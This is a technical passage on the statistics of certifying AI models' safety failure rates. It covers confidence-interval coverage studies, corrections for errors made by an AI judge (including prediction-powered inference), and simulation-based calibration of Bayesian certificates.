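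More data does not solve the problem. When the options are equally good, chance differences decide which one gets the extra observations, and the estimation error in the second mean is about as large as those differences. Both shrink at the same rate as the experiment grows, so the simulated experiments still allocate observations differently from the real one.

Cho and colleagues restored the nominal error rate by deliberately overestimating the second option's mean. They added ln(ln N)/√N to the estimate, where N is the number of observations of the second option. For 500 observations, this adds about 0.08 standard deviations. A higher second mean leaves fewer observations of the first option in the simulations, so the first option's simulated average varies more and the test requires stronger evidence to reject the claim. Using the highest possible value for the second mean would also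 control the error rate, but the test would miss more real differences.

The alternative is to try every value of the nuisance parameters and reject the claim only if all of them lead to rejection. With 100 values for each of three unknown means and 200 simulations per combination, testing one claim takes 200 million simulated experiments. The optimistic method takes only 200, but its guarantee holds only as the experiment becomes large, whereas Yang and colleagues' guarantee holds at any sample size.

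In a safety test, the correlation between prompts from one template is often a nuisance parameter. Suppose each template has ten prompts and the true correlation is 0.2, but the tester estimates 0.1 and sets the pass mark by simulating at that value. If there are enough templates for the average score to be roughly normal, a boundary model passes about 8.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Had the tester used 0.3, the model would pass about 2.9% of the time. Overestimating the correlation is therefore cautious for this test, but the cautious direction may be less obvious in other tests. Cho and colleagues had to prove separately for each of three types of experiment that overestimating the rival options was enough.

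## What coverage studies have found for directly scored tests

Most testers use a standard interval and rely on other people's evidence that it works, rather than simulating their own test. Two recent studies measured how often the usual intervals contain the true value when the tester scores each answer directly rather than using an AI judge, which can make errors. Both examined two-sided intervals, usually at 95%, so their results have to be converted for a certificate, which uses only the upper bound.

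### The normal approximation with up to 100 questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. For pass/fail scores, the CLT-based interval is the Wald interval. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total.

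With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. The percentile bootstrap also had coverage below the nominal level, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely before seeing the data, stayed close to the nominal level at every test size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true accuracy more often than claimed.

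The researchers then simulated three harder settings. In the first, questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. In small tests, normal intervals contained the true value less often than their nominal level, even with standard errors adjusted for clustering. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached that level at every test size. In the second, two models answered separate sets of questions, and the normal interval for the difference in accuracy had coverage far below the nominal level in small tests. In the third, both models answered the same questions, and again only the Bayesian intervals kept their nominal coverage when there were few questions.

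The main experiments favoured the Bayesian methods because the true accuracies and the strength of the clustering were drawn from the same distributions that the Bayesian models used as priors. Under this design, a 95% Bayesian interval covers the truth in 95% of simulations by construction, at any sample size. Bowyer and colleagues also ran versions with mismatched priors, in which the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide in small tests but improved quickly with more data.

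The 92.5% figure understates the risk of wrongly certifying a model. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly, so the interval missed equally often at each end, on average 3.75% of the time instead of 2.5%. But only one in 20 simulated models had a failure rate below 5%, so the average mostly reflects models with higher failure rates. With 100 questions and a 5% limit, the upper end of the 95% Wald interval falls below the limit if the model fails two questions or fewer. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% does that 11.8% of the time.

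Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because that size depends on the context. The limit matters a lot. In the earlier examples with about 300 trials, the Wald rule's false-pass rate was 6.5% at a 5% limit but 19.9% at a 1% limit.

### Tests with 15 to 100 items

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared more methods on more kinds of score. The synthetic data covered 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1, and 13 distributions of ratings from 1 to 5. Some were deliberately difficult, such as continuous scores of which 70% are exactly zero. A second set of simulations drew random subsets of real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark's average as the true value.

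Arawjo recommends a different interval for each kind of data:

- **Wilson** for one model's pass rate.
- **Logit-t** for one model's average score or rating, and for differences in continuous scores. It calculates a Student's t interval on the log-odds scale, so the result can't leave the possible range.
- **Bonett–Price** for the difference between two models' pass rates on the same items. It adds artificial disagreements between the models before applying the Wald formula.
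- **Normal-inverse-gamma**, a Bayesian interval with a weak prior on the mean and variance, for differences in ratings.

The table compares them with the percentile bootstrap on synthetic data, at a nominal 95%.

| Data | Recommended interval: average coverage | Worst setting | Percentile bootstrap: average coverage | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pass/fail | 95.3% | 90.8% | 82.5% | 16.6% |
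| One model, continuous | 95.1% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 37.4% |
| One model, ratings | 95.6% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 83.4% |
| Two models, pass/fail | 97.9% | 91.7% | 78.1% | 1.0% |
| Two models, continuous | 95.0% | 86.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Two models, ratings | 95.2% | 87.3% | 93.2% | 70.3% |

The very low coverage figures come largely from samples in which every result is the same. For example, a model with a 2% failure rate has no failures in 74% of samples of 15.

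Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than claimed in nearly every case, and advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. In comparisons of two models on pass/fail items, no bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. For one model's pass rate, the studentized bootstrap averaged 74.5% coverage, less than the percentile method, although it has better theoretical accuracy for continuous data. Coverage was closer to 95% for graded scores, where percentile intervals for one model with 100 items contained the true average 94.0% of the time for continuous scores and 94.6% for ratings.

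Arawjo makes a partial exception for the smooth bootstrap, which adds random noise to the resamples. Its coverage averaged above 95% for ratings and for differences in continuous scores, but reached only 92.8% for one model's continuous scores.

### Eight prompts on 20 items

Arawjo illustrates the problem using the example of a developer choosing among eight prompts for a small language model that sorts messages into categories. The example uses real results from running all eight prompts on 120 support tickets with known categories. Arawjo drew 20 tickets at random, compared all 28 pairs of prompts, and repeated this 5,000 times.

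The percentile bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference in 88% of draws, and the BCa intervals in 82%. BCa also reported a difference between equally good prompts 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even after a correction for 28 simultaneous comparisons, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for the Bonett–Price intervals. The trade-off is that Bonett–Price intervals are less able to detect differences in small samples. They ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80 tickets.

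A safety tester faces the same problem when certifying that a new model version fails at most, say, two percentage points more often than the old one. Each pair of prompts can be compared in either order, so averaged over both orders, each end of the interval misses half as often as the whole interval. The average miss rate at each end is therefore 6% for the percentile method and 9% for BCa, against a nominal 2.5%. These averages don't give the false-pass rate of a particular certificate, because all the misses for one pair may fall at the same end, and the example wasn't designed to include the boundary case, a pair whose true difference equals the two-point margin.

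### From two-sided coverage to a pass mark

Total coverage sets a ceiling on the false-pass rate. If a two-sided interval covers the true value 90.8% of the time when the failure rate equals the limit, its upper end falls below the limit, giving a false pass, at most 9.2% of the time. Coverage of 90.8% is the Wilson interval's worst result in Arawjo's simulations. For the percentile bootstrap on continuous scores, the ceiling is 62.6%, which is too high to be useful. The actual rate depends on how the misses are split between the two ends of the interval, and the split can be very uneven for skewed severity scores.

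For independent pass/fail trials, the binomial formula gives the false-pass rate. The next table uses a failure-rate limit of 5% and shows the fewest failure-free trials needed to pass under each method. The percentages show how often a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would complete that many trials without a failure.

| Upper bound | Nominal 2.5% (from a two-sided 95% interval) | Nominal 5% (from a two-sided 90% interval) |
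|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 72 items, 2.5% | 59 items, 4.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 71 items, 2.6% | 58 items, 5.1% |
| Wilson | 73 items, 2.4% | 52 items, 6.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 49 items, 8.1% | 38 items, 14.2% |

The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to rates near zero and one. In Arawjo's simulations, its intervals looked as good as Wilson's, with average coverage of 95.6% and a worst case of 89.0%. Arawjo chose Wilson mainly to avoid a Bayesian method. The choice matters far more for a certificate. If a test uses a Jeffreys bound and passes only models with no observed failures, a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit passes about three times as often as the nominal error rate allows.

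The Wilson bound stays within its claimed error rate here at 2.5% but not at 5%, so evidence about 95% intervals doesn't carry over to 90% intervals. The bound from a uniform prior is safer. It always equals the Clopper–Pearson bound with the same number of failures and one extra success, so it is lenient by at most one trial.

### Tests that stop early

All these intervals assume that the tester fixed the number of items in advance, rather than stopping once the result looked precise enough.

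*CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that allows testing to stop early. It scores items one at a time from a fixed pool, favouring those where a quick prediction of the score is likely to be wrong, and corrects for the uneven selection. For every candidate value of the pool's average score, it tracks a number that starts at 1 and grows as evidence against that value accumulates. For the correct value, the chance that this number ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The method discards any value whose number reaches 40, and the remaining values form the interval. This uses half of the 5% error allowance, and the other half covers the difference between the pool and the wider population of tasks.

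The researchers checked the method with 50 runs of 1,000 simulated evaluations, each with a new pool. Each evaluation stopped when the interval was five percentage points wide. The final interval missed the true value in 2.1% of evaluations, compared with 16.1% for an earlier method, Cer-Eval. Cer-Eval's proof assumes that the groups of items are fixed, but the method groups items using scores already collected and then uses the same scores to build the interval.

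*CELEUS* cautions that coverage at one stopping rule doesn't establish coverage at all times simultaneously. It also doesn't validate the paper's numerical shortcut, which tests only a grid of candidate values. The paper's proof does cover all times, but requires an exact calculation or a more conservative numerical version.

In the simulated setting, the true rate was above the interval's upper bound at most 2.1% of the time. But a certifier would probably stop as soon as the upper bound fell below the limit. Unlike waiting for a narrow interval, this rule favors stopping when chance has made the bound low. To check the rule's error rate, a tester would have to simulate models whose true rate is exactly at the limit and count how many ever have an upper bound below it.

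The method also needs a large pool. To allow for the difference between pool and population, *CELEUS* widens the interval at each end by

√( ln(80) / (2N) ),

where N is the pool size and scores run from 0 to 1. With 300 prompts this is 8.5 percentage points, so no model could pass under a 5% limit, even with a clean record on the whole pool. A 1% limit would require more than 21,900 prompts, compared with 299 for the exact binomial rule. A certificate that covers only the prompts in the pool doesn't need this allowance.

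### How much the studies can establish

Arawjo ran 2,000 repetitions per setting for single models, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points at 95% coverage, but only 300 for comparisons of two models, which gives 1.3 points. The worst-case figures for comparisons are therefore hard to interpret. If 1,000 settings all had exactly 95% coverage, the lowest of 1,000 independent estimates from 300 repetitions each would still be about 90%. The Wilson interval's worst coverage, 90.8%, comes from 2,000 repetitions and is too low to be due to chance.

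Slow methods get even fewer repetitions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) follows the ADEMP plan of Morris and colleagues, but long run times forced its researchers to cut the repetitions twice, to between 15 and 30 per setting. If an interval never misses in 30 repetitions, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 9.5%. If it never misses in 15, the bound is 18%. Such a study can reveal an interval whose coverage is far too low, but it can't confirm 95% coverage. The paper shows this uncertainty by reporting Clopper–Pearson bounds on its coverage estimates.

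Random subsets of a large benchmark are realistic in one respect, since the scores come from real models. But they are an imperfect stand-in for new tasks, for two reasons:

- A subset drawn without replacement lies closer to the average of its own pool than to the average of all similar tasks. If Arawjo drew the tickets this way, the typical error with 20 of the 120 is 9% smaller than it would be for new tickets, and with 80 it is 42% smaller. The 97% success rate with 80 tickets is then too optimistic for a developer who writes 80 new ones.
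- Random drawing breaks up clusters, such as prompts from one template, which real tests often contain.

Arawjo acknowledges that benchmark results can be imperfect predictors of underlying performance.

The two studies agree on using the Wilson interval for a single pass rate but disagree about how to compare two models on the same pass/fail items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their Bayesian method. In Arawjo's simulations, that method averaged 97.4% coverage with a worst case of 89.0%. Both figures are slightly below Bonett–Price's, though the gap between the worst cases is about the size of the simulation noise. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates above about 125 items. This may be because it draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior, and fewer of them fit the data as the sample grows.

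Neither study recommends Clopper–Pearson, because its intervals are wider than necessary. In Arawjo's pass/fail simulations, they were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average, but Clopper–Pearson was the only method whose coverage never fell below 95%. That is a good reason to prefer it for a certificate based on independent pass/fail trials, even though it causes more false alarms. There is no comparable default for clustered prompts, because the only method that worked in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations had been given the right distribution for the strength of the clustering.

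## When an AI judge does the scoring

The intervals compared so far assume that every score is correct. Scoring thousands of open-ended answers by hand is slow, so many testers have a second language model, the judge, mark each answer as acceptable or not. The judge makes mistakes, so a confidence interval calculated from its verdicts describes how often the judge marks answers unacceptable, not how often the tested model fails.

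### How judge errors shift the failure rate

Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags. "Positive" here means a flagged answer, not a passed test. If p is the model's true failure rate, the judge correctly flags a share p × TPR of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR. Together these give

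observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 60% of bad answers and 1% of good ones. A model that fails 6% of the time is unsafe, but it appears to fail only 4.5% of the time. A boundary model, which fails exactly 5% of the time, appears to fail 3.95% of the time. If the tester applies the Clopper–Pearson rule to the judge's verdicts, the boundary model passes 16% of the time with 300 answers, about 45% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 10,000. More data makes the test worse because the interval narrows around 3.95% instead of the true 5%.

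False flags have the opposite effect, making a model look worse than it is. If the limit is 1% and the judge flags 2% of good answers, even a flawless model appears to fail 2% of the time and will not pass a large test.

### A pass mark corrected for the judge

Feng and colleagues designed their certification test for this situation. It uses a small calibration set of answers with human labels and a large set that only the judge scores. The test has four steps:

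1. Run the judge on the calibration set as well, and estimate its TPR from the answers that humans marked as bad and its FPR from the rest.
2. Convert the limit L into the rate at which the judge would flag a boundary model's answers, L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L.
3. Subtract a safety margin from L′ to get the pass mark.
4. Pass the model if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than the pass mark.

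For a nominal level of 5%, the margin is 1.645 times

√( L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ),

where n is the number of judged answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. The first term covers chance variation in the large set, and the other two cover the uncertainty about the judge.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers. Suppose the calibration set has 25 bad answers and the judge's estimated TPR and FPR are 90% and 10%. Then L′ is 30%, the margin is 5 percentage points, and the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of its answers. A flag rate of 25% corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. About 98% of the variance under the square root comes from the 100 human labels, so judging more answers would barely shrink the margin.

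Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be for their test to cause fewer false alarms, in large samples, than a test that uses only the human labels. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and the model's failure rate is half the limit. By their formula, the judge can wrongly flag up to about 5% of good answers if the limit is 25%, but only about 0.2% if the limit is 1%. When failures are rare, almost all the answers are good, so false flags can outnumber real failures even if the judge wrongly flags only a small share of good answers.

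### What the theorem and the experiments establish

The paper's abstract promises control of the false-pass rate in finite samples. The theorem is weaker. It bounds the rate by the nominal level plus an error term of order

1/√n + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀,

and it doesn't give the constant that multiplies this term. The bound approaches 5% only as all three counts grow. With four failures in the calibration set, 1/√m₁ is 0.5, so the theorem says little about a real test of that size.

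The experiments support the test when failures are common. In the simulations, Feng and colleagues varied the true failure rate from 1% to 50% and ran each setting 1,000 times. They report false-pass rates within the nominal 5%, even for judges that wrongly flagged most good answers. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 5% from 6% reliably.

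They also tested small language models that classify comments as toxic or hateful, and answers from Alpaca-7B that people had labelled for safety. In these experiments they kept the model fixed and varied the limit from 1% to 99%. One classifier had an error rate of 41% throughout, so at a 1% limit the test only had to reject a model that failed 41 times as often as allowed, and the calibration sets still contained plenty of failures. The hard case at that limit is a model that fails 1% of the time.

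An example from the paper's appendix shows how a false pass happens. The same classifier faced a 30% limit, with 25 human labels. The judge flagged 9 of the 17 answers that humans had marked as good, so its estimated FPR was 53%, which raised the pass mark to 46%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large set, so the classifier passed. A tester could have noticed the problem, because a useful judge's overall flagging rate can't be lower than its FPR. Solving the formula for the true failure rate gives −17%, which is impossible, but the test doesn't check for such values.

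### Rare failures

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement. The problem is severe when the limit is strict. If a model fails 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 human-labelled answers will contain no failures. The TPR estimate is then zero divided by zero, so the pass mark can't be calculated.

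The test is more dangerous when the calibration set contains only one or two failures. If the judge flags all of them, its estimated true positive rate (TPR) is 100%, and the term in the margin for uncertainty in that estimate is zero. The test then works as if the judge were known to catch every failure.

Suppose the judge flags 60% of bad answers and no good ones, the limit is 1%, and the tester has 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers. The judge flags 0.6% of a boundary model's answers. If it caught every failure in the calibration set, the pass mark is about 0.84%, and the model almost always passes. If it missed any, the model almost never passes. The chance that the calibration set contains at least one failure and the judge catches them all is

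0.996^100 − 0.99^100 = 30%.

The false-pass rate is about 30% rather than 5%, even if the tester refuses every model whose calibration set has no failures. If the tester instead draws new calibration sets until one contains a failure, the rate rises to 48%.

People would need to label about 3,000 answers from a boundary model to get 30 failures for the calibration set. They can certify a model directly by scoring 299 answers, if none of them is a failure.

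### One calibration set or the average over many

According to the theorem, the false-pass rate is controlled "conditioned on" the calibration set. Taken literally, this means the rate is near 5% for every calibration set, which is impossible when the judged set is large.

In the earlier example, the limit is 25% and the judge's true TPR and FPR are 90% and 10%. The judge flags 30% of a boundary model's answers on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.46 points across sets of 10,000 answers. With the typical calibration set above, the pass mark is 25%, so the boundary model almost never passes. If the judge instead happens to flag 24 of the 25 bad calibration answers and 13 of the 75 good ones, the pass mark rises to 31.3% and the boundary model passes 99.8% of the time.

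As the judged set grows, the false-pass rate for any given calibration set tends to 0 if its pass mark is below 30% and to 1 if it is above. The 5% can therefore only be an average, roughly equal to the share of calibration sets that put the pass mark above 30%. The proof does average, because it treats the estimated TPR and FPR as random, and the appendix of Feng and colleagues states the guarantee as an expectation over both data sets.

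An error rate that holds only on average across calibration sets may be enough for a regulator who receives certificates from many developers, each with its own calibration set. It is less useful to a developer who calibrates a judge once and then certifies ten versions of a model. If that one calibration set is misleading, all ten versions can pass even if they are all boundary cases.

A simpler test shows the difference and also works for rare failures. Suppose the limit is 1% and the tester has 30 answers that humans have confirmed as failures. The judge must flag all 30. It then scores 299 new answers, humans review any that it flags, and the model passes if they confirm no failures. Because of the human review, false flags don't count. A boundary model passes with probability

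TPR^30 × (1 − 0.01 × TPR)^299.

This increases with the TPR, so the worst case is a perfect judge, which gives 0.99^299, or 4.95%. The calculation is exact and uses no normal approximation.

Testing the judge on four known failures instead of 30 would give the same worst case of 4.95%, but only on average. A judge that misses half of all failures has a 6% chance of flagging all four, and if it does, every boundary model it scores afterward has a 22% chance of passing. The same judge would flag all 30 less than once in a billion attempts. To have more than a 5% chance of flagging all 30, a judge must catch at least 90% of failures, and a boundary model scored by such a judge passes at most 6.6% of the time.

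The test relies on the judge catching the known failures as often as it would catch the certified model's failures. Failures collected from older models may be easier for the judge to spot.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating the TPR or FPR. The tester takes the judge's average over the large set and adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) on the labelled set.

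Suppose the judge flags 4.0% of 10,000 answers. On 500 other answers, humans find 30 failures (6.0%) and the judge flags 21 (4.2%). Adding the 1.8-point difference to the judge's 4.0% gives an estimated failure rate of 5.8%. The standard error combines the variation in the judge's scores on the 10,000 answers with the variation in the differences between human and judge scores on the 500.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare PPI with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the formula for the observed rate to get

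p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

PPI has been proved to be unbiased at every sample size and to have a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Rogan–Gladen divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies the errors in its other estimates. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's scores by a weight. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no scores, no method can do better in large samples than PPI++ with the best weight.

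The table shows the results of their variance formulas for a model that fails 5% of the time, with 500 human labels and 10,000 answers scored by the AI judge. The judge flags 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones.

| Method | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 0.97 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 points |
| PPI | 1.10 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.80 points |

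In this example, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both less precise than the human labels alone. PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight of 0.42 and is as precise as about 734 human labels alone would be. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones is 0.33. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if this is at least 0.4, the level at which the judge in Arawjo's simulations added about as much precision as 50% more human labels.

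In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference (PPI) usually caused fewer false alarms than their own test. They still consider their test useful because it reports the judge's true and false positive rates, which help a tester choose a judge. No method did better than a hypothetical test given the exact values of both rates.

PPI is no safer when failures are rare. The judge described earlier flags 60% of bad answers and no good ones. If a model's true failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit, this judge and the humans disagree on 0.4% of its answers, so a set of 100 human labels has a 67% chance of containing no disagreement. When that happens, the correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, and the model almost always passes.

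Arawjo warns that when the judge agrees with every label, PPI treats this as proof that the judge is perfect. A possible fix is to add two artificial items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it misses. With 100 labels, this raises the upper bound by about 2.3 percentage points, so no model can pass if the limit is 1%.

### Labels that also trained the judge

A PPI interval can be far too narrow if the labels used to correct the judge were also used to build the judge. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated 500 items with continuous scores, some of them labelled. They fitted a flexible prediction rule to the labelled items, then used the same labels to correct its predictions. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 10,000 runs.

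| Share labelled | Rule fitted to the same labels | Rule fitted with cross-fitting | Crude rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (50 labels) | 57.9% | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| 20% (100 labels) | 84.4% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| 30% (150 labels) | 91.3% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

The fitted rule partly fits the random noise in the labelled scores, so its errors are smaller on those items than on new ones, and the interval is too short. With 50 labels, the interval's average length was 0.83, compared with 1.97 under cross-fitting, which here divides the labels into five groups and predicts each group with a rule fitted to the other four. The crude rule was inaccurate, but its coverage was almost correct because it was made without using the labels.

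Without cross-fitting, coverage was even lower in a second simulation with a different curve, at 41.8%, 70.0% and 83.4%. Coverage improved with more data, reaching 87.1% in the first simulation with 2,000 items, 10% of them labeled.

These figures are for two-sided intervals. If the misses are split evenly between the two sides, which is plausible because the estimates had almost no bias, the upper bound in the worst row of the table is below the true value about 21% of the time instead of 2.5%. The scores were not pass/fail verdicts, so the 21% isn't the false-pass rate of any particular safety test.

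The problem arises when a tester uses the calibration set to adjust or choose the judge, either by rewriting its instructions after reading its mistakes on that set or by trying several judges and keeping the one that agrees best with the labels. An off-the-shelf judge that nobody has adjusted avoids the problem because it is fixed in advance. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as cheating and says the judge must be tuned on separate data. Feng and colleagues also require a separate set for choosing the judge, or a correction for the number of judges tried.

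### High agreement with humans

Many researchers skip the correction. They check that the judge agrees well with humans on a small sample, then run ordinary statistics on its scores. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. By convention, values above 0.8 count as "almost perfect".

Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that didn't differ and counted how often an ordinary statistical test on the judge's scores found a difference. For yes-or-no scores, this error rate fell as the judge's agreement with humans (kappa) rose, but at a kappa of 0.81 it could still be about 37% instead of 5%. For ratings from 1 to 5, the error rate was highest at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90 and returned to 5% only above 0.99. A judge that slightly favours one group but is otherwise consistent agrees closely with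 humans. Its scores also contain little noise, so the test easily detects the bias, which then looks like a real difference between the groups.

High agreement between a judge and humans can hide a false pass, as well as the spurious difference between groups that Arawjo describes. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time, and the judge flags 70% of bad answers and no good ones. The judge agrees with humans on 98.5% of answers, with a kappa of 0.82, but the model appears to fail only 3.5% of the time. Under a 5% limit, the model passes the 300-trial Clopper–Pearson test 27% of the time, compared with 3.4% if the judge scored every answer correctly.

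Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 student essays on four topics. Six AI judges scored the essays, and their average scores agreed with those of human raters at a kappa of 0.66. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for the same essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). Arawjo then drew 30 essays per topic for human labelling and applied a PPI correction, repeating this 300 times. The corrected test was significant in 5.0% of the draws.

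This result depends on drawing the labelled items at random. If humans label only the answers that the judge flagged, they find its false flags but none of the failures it missed. The correction then lowers the estimated failure rate, even when the judge misses more failures than it falsely flags. Random sampling can't reveal mistakes that the human raters share with the judge, since every method here treats the human label as correct.

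## Simulation-based calibration of Bayesian certificates

The tests described so far pass a model when an unsafe one would be unlikely to produce such good results. A Bayesian certificate instead passes a model when the probability that the model is safe, given the results, exceeds a threshold such as 95%. Simulation-based calibration checks whether software computes that probability correctly, not how often an unsafe model would pass.

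### Prior and posterior

A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the failure rate before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each possible failure rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, which describes what the tester should believe after the test.

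A beta prior keeps the arithmetic simple for independent pass/fail trials. A Beta(a, b) prior is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where p is the failure rate. After y failures in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y). With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes as a common choice in safety applications.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the prior is Beta(1, 99), which has an average failure rate of 1%. After n trials without a failure, the posterior probability that the model is unsafe is 0.99^(99 + n). With 200 trials this is 4.95%, so the model passes.

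*AgentAssay* offers a Bayesian rule for checking a new version of an AI agent against the old one. The rule uses the probability that the new version's pass rate has dropped by more than a set margin. The new version fails if this probability is above an upper threshold and passes if it is below a lower one. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

Most realistic certificates have no such formula. If prompts come from 30 templates with different failure rates, the posterior covers all 30 rates at once, and how much they vary. Software usually approximates it by drawing random values, often with Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw starts from the previous one. Mistakes in the code can make the result wrong, and so can the approximation itself. The FDA's draft guideline *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that such a sampler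 may not explore part of the posterior adequately, and that other approximations may be inaccurate.

Some approximations are less accurate when failures are rare. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) tested a fast approximation called INLA on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. They found a slight bias, which they attributed to the limited information in low counts. They consider INLA adequate for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country where it is 0.1%.

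### The procedure

Talts and colleagues designed simulation-based calibration to detect such errors. For the 200-trial certificate, it works as follows:

1. Draw a true failure rate from the prior.
2. Simulate 200 trials of a model with that failure rate.
3. Run the software on the simulated results and take 99 independent draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the true rate. This count is the *rank* of the true rate, from 0 to 99.
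5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.
6. Check whether the histogram is flat, apart from chance variation.

Talts and colleagues found that about 20 runs per bar work well. With 100 possible ranks, that means 2,000 runs if each rank has its own bar, or 400 if five neighbouring ranks share one. They also draw a band that covers 99% of the chance variation in each bar, so about one bar in a hundred falls outside it even if the software is correct.

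Simulation-based calibration has to draw a new true rate from the prior for each run, because otherwise we don't know what correct software should produce. A coverage study holds the true rate constant, and correct Bayesian software can miss a particular fixed rate far more than 5% of the time.

### Why the ranks are uniform

Write θ for the true rate and y for the simulated results. Steps 1 and 2 produce the pair with probability density π(θ) × π(y | θ). By Bayes' theorem,

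π(θ) × π(y | θ) = π(y) × π(θ | y),

so we could have produced the same pairs by drawing the results first and then drawing the true rate from the posterior. If the software is correct, its L draws come from that same posterior. Given the results, the true rate and the L draws are therefore L + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on, which gives

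P(rank = r | y) = 1/(L + 1) for every r from 0 to L.

Since this holds for every set of results, it also holds on average over them.

The same argument works for any *test quantity*, meaning any number calculated from the true rate and the results. If the true value ties with some of the draws, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, choose its position among them at random, which keeps the ranks uniform.

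### Reading the histogram

The shape of an uneven histogram indicates what is wrong with the posterior.

| Shape | Error in the posterior | Likely effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, high at both ends | Too narrow | Too many false passes |
| Dome, high in the middle | Too wide | Too many false alarms |
| Slope rising to the right | Failure rates too low | Too many false passes |
| Slope falling to the right | Failure rates too high | Too many false alarms |

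High ranks are the dangerous ones because they mean most of the posterior lies below the true failure rate. If more than 5% of the ranks fall in the top twentieth of the histogram, the upper 95% bound falls below the true failure rate too often.

Suppose a bug makes the software count every result twice. After 100 trials without a failure, it reports a 95% probability that the model is safe and certifies it, although the correct probability is 86.5%. In a simulation with 100 trials per run, about 10% of the ranks fall in the top twentieth and 9% in the bottom twentieth, instead of 5% in each. The histogram of ranks is therefore U-shaped, and a few hundred runs are enough to show this.

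A cup-shaped rank histogram can also appear when the posterior is correct. Successive draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo resemble each other, so they tend to lie on the same side of the true value. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only draws spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent, such as every tenth draw.

A histogram covers the whole prior, so the extra high ranks may come from models far from the limit, where they don't change any verdict. A more direct check uses the same simulations to measure what share of the models that pass are unsafe. If the posterior is correct, this share should be at most 5%, apart from chance variation. With the double-counting mistake, it is 13.5%.

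### Software that ignores the data

Software that always returns the prior, whatever the test results, produces a flat rank histogram for the failure rate. The true rate and the software's draws all come from the prior, so every rank is equally likely.

With a Beta(1, 299) prior, the probability that a model is safe is 95.05% before any testing. Software that made this mistake and returned the prior would therefore certify every model, including one that failed all its trials.

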